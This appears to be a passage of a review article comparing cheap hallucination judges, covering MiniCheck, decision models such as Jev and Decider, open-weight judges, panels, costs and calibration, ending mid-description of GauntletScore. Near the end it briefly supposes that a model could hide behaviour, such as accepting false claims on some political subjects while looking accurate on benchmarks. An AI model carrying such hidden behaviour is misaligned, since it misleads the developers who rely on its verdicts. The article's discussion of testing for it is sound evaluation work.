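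The other method starts from real news articles, so that the model also sees documents written by people. The researchers cut each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence. They then deleted sentences from each part one at a time, and GPT-4 checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts of the article, which sometimes support it indirectly.

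Tang and colleagues trained Flan-T5-Large, an open model with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 examples derived from about 400 Wikipedia claims and 300 news articles, plus 21,000 from ANLI, an older entailment dataset. The resulting model, MiniCheck-FT5, reads a document and a claim and returns a score from 0 to 1. A claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. ANLI labels contradictions separately, but the researchers merged them with the neutral pairs, so MiniCheck's score doesn't distinguish contradictions from facts missing from the document.

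Three of the researchers checked 80 of the invented examples and agreed on the right answers. The automatic labels matched these answers about 79% of the time, and each researcher's own first labels matched them about 86% of the time. Even with these labeling errors, adding the invented examples to ANLI as training data raised the model's average balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.7%. The five-step method of making the examples also seems to have mattered. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to insert errors into correct summaries, a model trained on the results scored below chance on the examples made by the five-step method.

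### Where the 400-fold saving comes from

Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck-FT5 on 13,000 claims from ten existing datasets. It averaged 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% and slightly above Claude 3 Opus's 74.1%. The best earlier specialised checker, AlignScore, reached 70.4%, despite being trained on 4.7 million examples.

GPT-4 cost $107 for the whole test in charges from OpenAI. For their own model, the researchers measured the running time on one graphics processor and multiplied it by the $0.80 an hour that a cloud company charged for such a processor. This came to $0.24, or about 18 minutes of computing:

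$107 ÷ $0.24 ≈ 446

The saving depends heavily on which model MiniCheck is compared with and how both are used. GPT-3.5 did the same test for $4.75, only 20 times the cost of MiniCheck, though its accuracy was five points lower. The estimate for MiniCheck also assumes that the processor is always busy, whereas a company that checks a few answers an hour would pay for a lot of idle time. GPT-4 can also check all the sentences of a summary in one call instead of making a separate call for each. On two datasets of meeting and interview summaries, this cut the bill from $16.70 to $6.72 with about the same accuracy.

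MiniCheck also saved money because it did not need claims split into single facts. It was trained to check several facts at once, and splitting the claims lowered its average by 1.4 points. Splitting would also have multiplied the cost by two to four.

### LLM-AggreFact

The ten datasets became LLM-AggreFact, now a standard benchmark for specialised checkers. Its maintainers later added RAGTruth as the eleventh. Two datasets contain summaries of news articles, and two contain summaries of interviews and council meetings. Others contain answers from chatbots and search engines, steps in a model's reasoning, or Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite.

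A checker's score is the plain average of its balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets, so RAGTruth, with more than half of the 29,320 test claims, counts the same as WiCE, the Wikipedia collection, with 358. This stops RAGTruth from dominating the score, but it gives more weight to each unsupported claim in datasets that have few of them. AggreFact-CNN, one of the news collections, has only 57. Catching one more of these raises a checker's catch rate there by 1.75 points, its balanced accuracy by half of that, and its overall score by 0.08 points. Catching one more unsupported claim in RAGTruth raises the overall score by only 0.004 points.

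MiniCheck soon had successors. Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-MiniCheck on synthetic data from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. It topped the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the leaderboard's maintainers credited the selection of its training data. Hobbs and Hinson place FactCG and IBM's Granite Guardian in the same line of models. FactCG's developers focused on examples that require several steps of inference. Vectara's HHEM is smaller than any of these models, but its open version did worse than Bespoke-MiniCheck in a comparison by Tamber and colleagues.

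### Decision models

On 15 September 2026 the company TypeSafe announced Jev, which generalises the idea of a model that returns only a verdict. Jev accepts a text together with questions that have fixed sets of answers. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* describes three kinds of question. "Choice" picks one of several options, "Score" rates the text against a rubric, and "Noul" estimates whether a statement is true. TypeSafe trains Jev by reinforcement learning to give probabilities that match how often it is right. Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counts at least twenty alternatives that appeared within about four weeks, including models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Perplexity.

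Decision models only partly fit this view. They are cheap because they return a single token instead of an explanation, but they are neither very small nor trained only to check claims. Clef, for example, is Cloudflare's adaptation of an open general model with 27 billion parameters. Developers who use it write their own questions, so it can also sort customer emails. They can also offer "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as separate answers, which is an advantage over MiniCheck.

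By November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The table shows the balanced accuracy, in per cent, that Hobbs and Hinson recorded on 15 November.

| Model | Owner | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA | WiCE | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 87.1 | probably |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 85.8 | yes |
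| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 87.1 | yes |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 83.9 | no |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 82.7 | unclear |

Cloudflare put Clef's weights on Hugging Face on 1 October under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Blanco (2026) reports in *Cloudflare lanza Clef, su modelo de decisión open source*. Perplexity uses the same licence for Decider, while Le Fil IA describes Jev's weights as closed. Bespoke Labs has a Hugging Face page for nimble-v4-max, which usually means anyone can download the model. Liquid AI has released the weights of one d1 model, but that doesn't show whether d1-ultra's weights are available.

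The order of the five means little because their scores are within one point of each other, and Hobbs and Hinson found that the 95% interval for a single system's score was about two points wide. nimble-v4-max leads Clef by 0.4 points, a gap Clef would have closed by catching five more unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN.

Scores have also risen only modestly since 2024. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4%, less than four points above MiniCheck-FT5, which has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters. Two fifths of that gain comes from WiCE, where the score rose from 72.2% to 87.1%. On AggreFact-CNN, MiniCheck-FT5 scored 69.9%, higher than any of the five. That dataset has so few unsupported claims that the lead could be luck, but there is no sign of improvement on it.

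The case depends on cheap models keeping up with the latest general ones, though, not on large gains over MiniCheck. On this benchmark, they nearly keep up. Hobbs and Hinson gave a sample of 2,992 claims to an unnamed frontier model, which scored 79.6%, compared with 78.7% and 77.8% for two commercial decision models.

### Five decision models against GPT-6 Sol

LLM-AggreFact covers only one kind of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds, using 9,852 items from six labelled datasets. It compared GPT-6 Sol, a general OpenAI model that writes text, with five decision models, including GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers through a special service for decisions. Every model received the same text and definition of the error, and answered whether the error was present.

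The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Type of error | Jev | d1 | Clef | Decider v1.1 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Invents or overstates facts | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Contradicts or goes beyond the context | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
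| Breaks an instruction | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

Decider and Jev matched GPT-6 Sol on the check that matters here, shown in the third row. The best decision model was within three points of Sol on false facts and slightly ahead on invented ones. On texts that contradict themselves and on broken instructions, even the best decision model was four to eight points behind. These tasks often require a judge to compare distant parts of a text or work through a list of requirements, which a model that answers in one token may have less opportunity to do. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

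The choice of decision model mattered more than the choice between the best ones and Sol. GPT-6 Luna flagged 70% of faithful answers, and Clef missed 60% of unfaithful ones. Decider and Sol tied, but they tended to make opposite errors. Decider flagged 3% of faithful answers and missed 31% of unfaithful ones, while Sol flagged 29% of faithful answers and missed 6% of unfaithful ones.

A model's leaderboard score can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a slightly different task. Clef has a balanced accuracy of 87.3% on RAGTruth on the leaderboard, where it judges one claim at a time. When Liu and colleagues had it judge whole RAGTruth answers with their own prompt, its balanced accuracy fell to 68.2%. Jev's fell less, from 87.0% to 82.5%, with the same version tested both times.

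The tie on context also depended on which models had written the answers being judged. The answers in RAGTruth come from models from 2023 or earlier, and about half of those in the test came from Llama 2. On the Llama 2 answers, Decider scored 85% and Sol 78%. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest models in the collection, Decider scored 54%, barely better than guessing, while Jev scored 66% and Sol 80%. Sol also led Decider by ten points on summaries, while Decider did better on texts written from structured data. The overall tie is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to check summaries by a current model.

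The study may underrate Sol as well, because Liu and colleagues asked it for a verdict without an explanation and tried only one prompt for each task. Jacovi and colleagues had found that GPT-4o judged much better when it had to go through an answer sentence by sentence and quote its evidence.

Judging all 9,852 items cost $0.21 with Decider and $30.80 with Sol, about 150 times as much. Decider took 0.3 seconds per item on average, and Sol took 2.1.

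### Overconfidence

A decision model's probabilities should help a developer decide when to ask for a second opinion. For this to work, answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for Jev, d1, Clef and Decider, 16 points for GPT-6 Sol and 18 points for GPT-6 Luna. The comparison with Sol is imperfect because Sol's confidence was a stated estimate, whereas the decision models return probabilities for their labels.

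An overconfident model's confidence scores are still useful if they are lower when the model is wrong. To test this, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative confidence score would get 50% and a perfect one 100%. The decision models averaged between 67% and 73%, so their confidence helps identify errors, but many errors have confidence similar to that of correct verdicts. The four less overconfident models had at least 90% confidence in 10% to 30% of their errors, compared with 69% for Sol.

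A developer can correct overconfidence with labelled examples, but the correction may not work on other material. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while the choice of model accounted for only 15%.

### A cascade of decision models

Liu and colleagues also used the probabilities to combine decision models in a cascade. It started with the most accurate decision model for each type of error, whereas most cascades start with the cheapest model. The first model's highest-confidence verdicts were kept, and the remaining answers went to the second-best model, which could pass some of them to the third. On context errors, the best arrangement was for Decider to judge every answer and for Jev to take over the 20% where Decider's confidence was lowest.

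This raised balanced accuracy on context errors to 84.6%, two points above both Decider alone and Sol. The cascades for the two kinds of factual error reached 82.2% and 84.6%, also slightly above Sol. All three cascades cost 1% to 3% as much as Sol. The one for context errors cost about 5 cents per thousand answers, compared with $4.10 for Sol.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on the same items. They then repeated the test, choosing the settings on four fifths of the items and measuring accuracy on the remaining fifth. Accuracy on context errors fell only slightly, to 84.2%. The gain over Decider alone remained, but the lead over Sol was no longer statistically significant for any type of error, so the cascade can be said to have matched Sol but not beaten it. The cascade didn't help with texts that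 contradict themselves, and helped only slightly with broken instructions.

On context errors, a majority vote of three decision models was less accurate than Decider alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Anyone can download the labels of LLM-AggreFact's test claims, so any model on the leaderboard may have been trained on them. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that they can't rule this out for the models in their own system. This is a problem for general models too, but it is more serious for a product whose makers advertise its place on the leaderboard, because they have a reason to train on similar examples. The study by Liu and colleagues isn't an independent check on context errors, because it used RAGTruth, whose labels are just as public.

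The scores make wholesale memorisation unlikely. ExpertQA has 3,702 test claims with public labels, yet all five leading models score about 60% on it. A model that had memorised the labels would do much better. It is harder to rule out milder effects, such as a model picking up the habits of a dataset's annotators. A private test set would help. Google DeepMind (2024) keeps half of the examples in FACTS Grounding private for this reason, but LLM-AggreFact has no private set. A buyer can get similar protection by labelling a few hundred of its own texts that no model has seen.

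### Long articles with one wrong detail

The low scores on AggreFact-CNN point to a real weakness. The dataset pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and a typical bad summary is correct except for one name, time or quantity. Hobbs and Hinson tested a decision model that caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 67%, while their frontier model reached 75% on a sample from the same dataset. Across the whole benchmark, the decision model's accuracy fell from 80% on contexts of under 200 words to 75% on those of 800 words or more, although the longer contexts come from a different mix of datasets.

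The number of errors in the text seems to matter as much as its length. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Decider caught 96% of the answers in which annotators had marked at least three unsupported passages, but only 57% of those with a single one. Sol caught 91% of the answers with a single one. Decider caught 42% of the answers that contained only errors the annotators considered subtle. As models improve, a larger share of their bad texts will probably have just one small mistake, which cheap judges are more likely to miss.

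Older checkers also have difficulty with long contexts. MiniCheck-FT5 reads a document in pieces of about 500 words, so it can miss support that depends on two distant passages. Jev accepts 64,000 tokens at once, which removes this limit.

The decision models do badly on AggreFact-CNN, and the best remedy is probably to check each sentence separately, as Hobbs and Hinson's system does. That system, which also uses several models, reached 76% on this benchmark. The best published score before that was FactCG's 70%. That version of FactCG builds on a model with only about 0.4 billion parameters, so small size alone doesn't explain the decision models' poor results.

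### A verdict without a reason

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that MiniCheck gives no reasons for its verdicts, and decision models share this limitation. A general model can identify which detail is wrong and quote the passage that contradicts it.

How much this matters depends on the use. A developer filtering training data can discard a rejected example without knowing what was wrong with it. In a newsroom or a law firm, a person has to deal with each rejection and will soon stop trusting a checker that can't explain its warnings.

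Tang and colleagues suggest judging a rejected text fact by fact, which shows where the problem is but not why it is one. Another solution is to check every text with the small model and have a general model explain only the rejections. If one text in ten is rejected, the more expensive general model processes only a tenth of the texts, and it can also overturn some false alarms. It doesn't process the texts that the small model accepts, though, so it can't catch the errors the small model missed.

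## The case for general open-weight models in place of proprietary ones

Specialised checkers save money by doing only one job, and supporters of general open-weight models want similar savings from a judge that can also do others. A model such as Llama or Qwen can apply a new criterion as soon as a developer rewrites its prompt, and it can explain its verdicts. Supporters admit that the best proprietary models are usually a little more accurate, but they argue that this small gain comes at a much higher price. Two large open-weight models came within about three points of GPT-4o in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues. Supporters also value having a fixed copy of the weights, which lets them run the same judge years later, read the probabilities behind its verdicts and keep their documents on their own machines.

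*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the open-weight Qwen3-32B to judge a large number of generated texts, on the grounds that proprietary judges would be too expensive at that scale and too hard to reproduce. Before choosing Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini and found a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that both judges put the texts in exactly the same order. This shows that the open judge could replace a small proprietary one, but not that either agreed with people. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* gives similar reasons, cost and lack of transparency, for checking answers with small open models instead of GPT-4.

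### What users of a closed model cannot know

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, make a systematic argument for open weights. They discuss research that tests a language model and draws conclusions about its future behaviour. By a closed model they mean a system that takes in text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its weights, a description of its design and enough code to calculate the probability of every possible next token. Their argument runs as follows:

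1. Test results tell us about a model's future behaviour only if the model stays the same.
2. They tell us about the language model only if they come from the model itself and not from other software around it.
3. Many research questions require more information than the text a model returns.
4. Users of a closed model can't be sure that it has stayed the same, can't separate it from the surrounding software, and see little except text.
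5. Closed models are therefore unsuitable for most research that measures, compares or explains language models, and researchers should use open weights where they can.

Closed models change over time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Owners of closed models also rarely disclose the hardware, software and numerical precision they use, all of which can affect what a model writes.

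The software around a proprietary model may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and a rule for choosing each word. If the model does well on a test, outsiders can't tell how much these additions contributed.

A model's text alone may not be enough for medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is. A user can ask a closed model to state its confidence, but the number it writes need not match the probability it calculated. Some owners reveal the probabilities of the words their model chose, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that gives the probabilities of words the user chooses.

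The case for using open-weight models in research has some exceptions. One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, even if the system is proprietary. Researchers can also use a proprietary model to produce something they can check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof.

Michaelov and colleagues also respond to the objection that closed models perform best. They argue that reported performance is a poor reason to choose a closed model, because the reports suffer from the same problems. This argument is too strong for judges, because a developer can measure a closed judge's current accuracy on labelled examples. However, this test can't show how accurate the judge will be after its owner's next update.

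The other objection is that open models require expensive hardware and expertise. Michaelov and colleagues answer that if a study's conclusions are unreliable, it isn't clear what anyone learns from it, however easy it was to do. They add that the obstacles are shrinking. Free software lets researchers run many models in the same way, and companies rent access to open models cheaply. Two research facilities, one in the United States and one in Europe, also let researchers examine the internal states of popular models for free.

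Michaelov and colleagues say that rented access fixes the version of the model, but also that numerical precision and software can change a model's output. A rented model is therefore fully fixed only if the host discloses both and keeps them constant.

### Does the argument apply to judges?

Michaelov and colleagues write about models as objects of study, but models used as judges also need to be stable, as the change of judges at FACTS Grounding showed. A company that uses a judge to block bad answers has a similar problem, because an update could suddenly make the judge stricter and cause it to block good answers too.

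Owners of proprietary models offer dated versions as a remedy. Michaelov and colleagues set a higher standard, under which owners would let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances of both. They knew of no owner that met it. Hobbs and Hinson used dated versions of three commercial models in their system but acknowledge that an exact rerun may be impossible later. They published the system's verdict on every claim, so others can check the score even if they cannot repeat the test. They plan to replace the commercial models with open-weight ones that they train and host themselves.

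The software around a model matters less when the model is used as a judge, because a developer wants correct verdicts and may not care which component produced them. It does matter when a filter stops the judge from answering, as Gemini's safety filters did in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*.

Access to probabilities has a direct practical use. Suppose an open-weight judge must answer "supported" or "unsupported", and at that point it gives the first word a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. The developer can calculate a score:

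score = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

The developer can then reject every claim that scores below, for example, 0.8, or choose the threshold that gives the best keep and catch rates on labelled examples. This makes a general model's threshold adjustable, like a specialised checker's, although its probabilities may be just as overconfident.

Open weights make a measurement repeatable only if researchers take some care. Michaelov and colleagues advise them to save a copy of the model, because its publisher may change or remove it, and to record the hardware and software. Only a few developers, such as those of OLMo and Pythia, publish the training data along with the weights, so most open-weight judges, like proprietary ones, may have been trained on a benchmark's answers.

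### Keeping documents on private machines

A judge needs the whole context, which may be a confidential document such as a patient's record or an unsigned contract. Developers can run an open-weight judge on their own machines, so they don't have to send the document to another company for every check, as they would with a proprietary judge.

This argument does not depend on accuracy figures, but it covers only one way data can leak. Someone may still break into the developer's machines. Many users of open weights also rent the machines, so another company still processes their data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support on a US-based provider's infrastructure, and one of them powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Such a company can still choose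 who sees its data, which has some value.

### Ten small judges against one frontier judge

The most direct evidence about price comes from RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro presented in September 2026. Hobbs and Hinson describe it as a panel of ten open-weight judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. On eight benchmarks of whether texts are faithful to their sources, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a frontier judge's, and it cost about 1/64 as much to run.

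RAIM combines the ten judges by logistic regression. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the judges' scores for a claim, a regression of this kind has the form

probability that the claim is supported = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁s₁ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

The constant b and the weights w₁ to w₁₀ come from labelled examples, so a reliable judge can count for more than a poor one, and two judges that always agree need not be counted twice. Onofri and Di Pietro fitted the weights on one part of the data and applied them to another, so that memorising labels could not raise the panel's score. Their method also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel will do better than its best member.

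It is useful to test whether a panel of judges beats its best member, because panels often don't. *SLMJury* (2026) tested majority votes among small judges on a different task with closed-ended problems. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Letting the judges debate made the results worse.

The explanation is that the best judges mostly made the same mistakes. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of their average error is

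ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K

Averaging ten judges whose errors are independent (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to a tenth of a single judge's. At ρ = 0.5 the variance is still 55% of a single judge's, and at ρ = 1 averaging does not reduce it.

Perplexity's cheap, downloadable Decider also competes with RAIM. It matched GPT-6 Sol on context errors in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different data and frontier judges, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a developer who wants open weights and has only one fixed question to ask may not need a general model.

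### Evidence from two other judging tasks

Two further studies compared open-weight judges with proprietary ones in more detail. Neither had the judges check a text against a source document, so their figures are only indirect evidence here.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to set difficult tasks and write criteria for a good answer. One criterion for a report on a vaccine fund was that it should mention how a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. Three models wrote answers, and the specialists marked whether each answer met each criterion, which produced 7,347 pairs of answers and criteria. The researchers used half of these pairs to test judges, which saw one answer and one criterion at a time and replied yes or no. This resembles the check discussed here, with the answer as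 the context and the criterion as the claim.

The score was macro-F1 minus a penalty for judges that favoured some of the three writers over others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 78.2%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 1.5 points behind. Running the test cost $41.46 with Gemini and $0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, the open-weight Kimi K2 was 0.2 points behind GPT-4.1 at 7% of the cost.

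The 1.2% figure overstates how expensive proprietary judges need to be. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 0.1 points lower, so a sensible buyer would have chosen Flash. Wang and colleagues also used list prices, though they note that discounts for repeated input can cut the cost of some judges by up to 90%.

Llama-3.1-405B scored only 0.9 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B, while the newer Llama-3.3-70B scored 3.4 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B. A developer with limited hardware may therefore gain more from a newer model than from a larger one.

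Checking mathematical proofs is harder. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight judges, two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged whether proofs that language models had written for olympiad problems were correct, and human experts had graded the same proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

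The researchers also had each judge check every proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. On this measure, the open-weight models were up to 25% behind the proprietary ones. This complicates the case for open weights, since even a fixed copy of a model can give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. Making the model always choose its most probable next token, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did, removes most of this variation but doesn't make the verdicts more likely to be right.

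Most of the gap in accuracy came from the open-weight judges accepting flawed proofs. They did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier judges, but the two groups wrongly rejected correct proofs about equally often. Sometimes a judge repeated the faulty step and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing argument itself and then passed the proof as complete. A judge checking a summary could make a similar mistake by filling a gap in the source with a plausible guess.

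Naik and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could find the errors with better prompts. They had an AI coding agent write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, using 140 flawed proofs. In one prompt, the model was told to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, so its habit of filling gaps helped to reveal errors. The model found 108 of the errors with the strictest single prompt and nearly all of them with a set of 12 prompts.

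Those prompts also rejected too many correct proofs, so the researchers developed a more balanced set. They run a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accept a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one of the three datasets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. The share of proofs on which its repeated verdicts agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

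Twelve calls to a judge with GPT-OSS-120B's price advantage on ProfBench would still be about seven times cheaper than one call to its proprietary rival, but a judge that was only ten times cheaper per call would no longer be cheaper. The frontier judges might also improve with better prompts. A badly chosen prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) also supports the idea that a good setup can make up for a smaller model. The researchers searched for good combinations of open-weight model and prompt, and found judges that matched or beat the established judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks chat models, at much lower cost. Here too the task differed from checking for contradictions, because the judge had to say which answer was better.

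### Good at a weak model's errors, poor at a strong model's

A study that did test agreement with a context gives reason for caution. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) had models turn small sets of facts into sentences that should add nothing to those facts. Each fact has three parts, such as "Harbour Museum, opened in, 1987". Two open-weight judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, checked each text for unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations between things. A text failed if any check found an error.

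The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on 110 sets of facts. Each set had two texts, one written by T5-large, an older model trained for this task, and one by Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. The catch and keep rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Writer | Judge | Bad texts caught | Good texts kept | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | DeepSeek | 11 of 14 | 86 of 96 | 0.56 |
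| T5-large | GLM | 11 of 14 | 93 of 96 | 0.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | DeepSeek | 1 of 9 | 96 of 101 | 0.07 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | GLM | 0 of 9 | 99 of 101 | −0.03 |

The raw agreement rate does not show the difference, because most of the texts are good. DeepSeek agreed with the human label on 97 of the 110 texts for each writer.

The two writing models mostly made different kinds of mistakes. T5-large got names wrong or reversed relations in 10 texts, of which DeepSeek caught all 10 and GLM caught 8. All nine of Nemotron's bad texts contained plausible additions that the facts didn't establish. T5-large made three such additions, and the judges flagged only one of the twelve.

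This result is encouraging for someone who wants to catch only contradictions, but it is a serious warning for anyone who wants to catch every unsupported claim, because the errors that remain in strong models' output are probably mostly additions. A judge tested on a weak model's output may therefore look much better than it will on a strong model's.

The numbers are small, so changing a few labels would shift them noticeably. One researcher labelled the texts, and another reviewed the disputed labels after seeing the judges' explanations, which may have made the judges look better. Both judges ran with reasoning turned off. Most importantly, the study had no proprietary judge, so it doesn't show that paying more would have helped. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that proprietary judges, too, were most likely to miss true statements that weren't in the article.

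### Licences and hosting

Some open-weight models have stricter licences than Clef and Decider, which use Apache 2.0. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A researcher who wants others to repeat a measurement should also check that the licence allows sharing the saved copy of the model.

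The hardware needed depends mainly on the size of the model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* ran each of five small judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, storing the weights at 4 bits each to save memory. At that precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 gigabytes, those of Qwen3-32B about 16, and those of a 120-billion-parameter model about 60. The text itself needs additional memory. Compressing a model can change its verdicts, so a developer should test the compressed version that will be used. Whether owning the hardware saves money depends on how heavily it is used.

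### The dispute over Chinese weights

Many of the open-weight judges described here are Chinese, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned American companies about such models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation began in April and focused on the models' origins, data and training. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

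The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

They also fear dependence. They say that state support lets Chinese developers sell at prices American rivals struggle to match, that the terms are already becoming stricter, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less certain about Beijing's plans. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control, and Webster concludes that the government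 has not yet decided how to balance them.

The chairmen also cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. They warn that some Chinese models have powerful hacking capabilities, and that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made twelve recommendations, which do not have the force of law. One is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Others are to build up American open-weight models and to require a list of the AI components in a product.

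*AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes open-weight models as cheaper than closed ones and less likely to leak data, because companies can run them locally. It also reports that on 25 August open-weight models handled 54% of the text processed through a service of the American company Vercel, and attributes most of that share to Chinese models. Xinhua has an obvious interest in promoting Chinese technology, but its point about local use is correct.

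The warning applies only partly to judges. A judge that runs on a company's own machines, without internet access or tools, can't send documents to China or attack anyone. Depending on a model is also less dangerous than depending on network equipment, because a developer can keep using a saved copy, or give the same prompt to another model and retest the judge on labelled examples.

Hidden behaviour is the more serious concern. A judge could be accurate on average and still accept false claims about a few political subjects, and a benchmark of news summaries and business documents would probably not reveal this. A developer can check for this bias by adding test examples on sensitive political subjects and comparing the verdicts with those of a judge model developed in another country.

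Companies that must avoid Chinese weights can use American models as judges, including Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B, which came within 1.5 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on ProfBench. The chairmen say that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price the market demands, but that is less of a problem for judging. Buyers of a specialised judge also have to check which model it was adapted from. Cloudflare is American, for example, but its Clef is an adaptation of another open model, which could come from another country.

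## Judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes

A judge that keeps 90% of supported claims and catches 70% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%, the same as a judge that keeps 70% and catches 90%. A specialised checker or an open-weight model that scores within a point or two of the frontier model therefore can't be assumed to do the same job, although supporters of cheap judges rely heavily on such near-ties to argue that it can.

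Such ties are common. Decider and GPT-6 Sol had the same score on context errors, but Sol wrongly flagged almost ten times as many faithful answers as Decider. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a tie between Jev and GPT-6 Astra, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%.

### GauntletScore and its three readers

Hobbs and Hinson published unusually detailed error rates in their November 2026 study of GauntletScore, the system that checks a text part by part. It combines three models, which they call readers. Readers A and B are commercial decision models, and Reader C is a general frontier model. The system works as follows:

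1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it has received and what needs checking.
2. Readers A and B answer closed questions about the parts of the claim, and each also compares the whole claim with the whole document.
3. If both find the claim supported with high confidence, the system accepts it. Otherwise Reader C checks it too.
4. A fixed formula combines the answers. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it, and a weighted vote settles disagreements.
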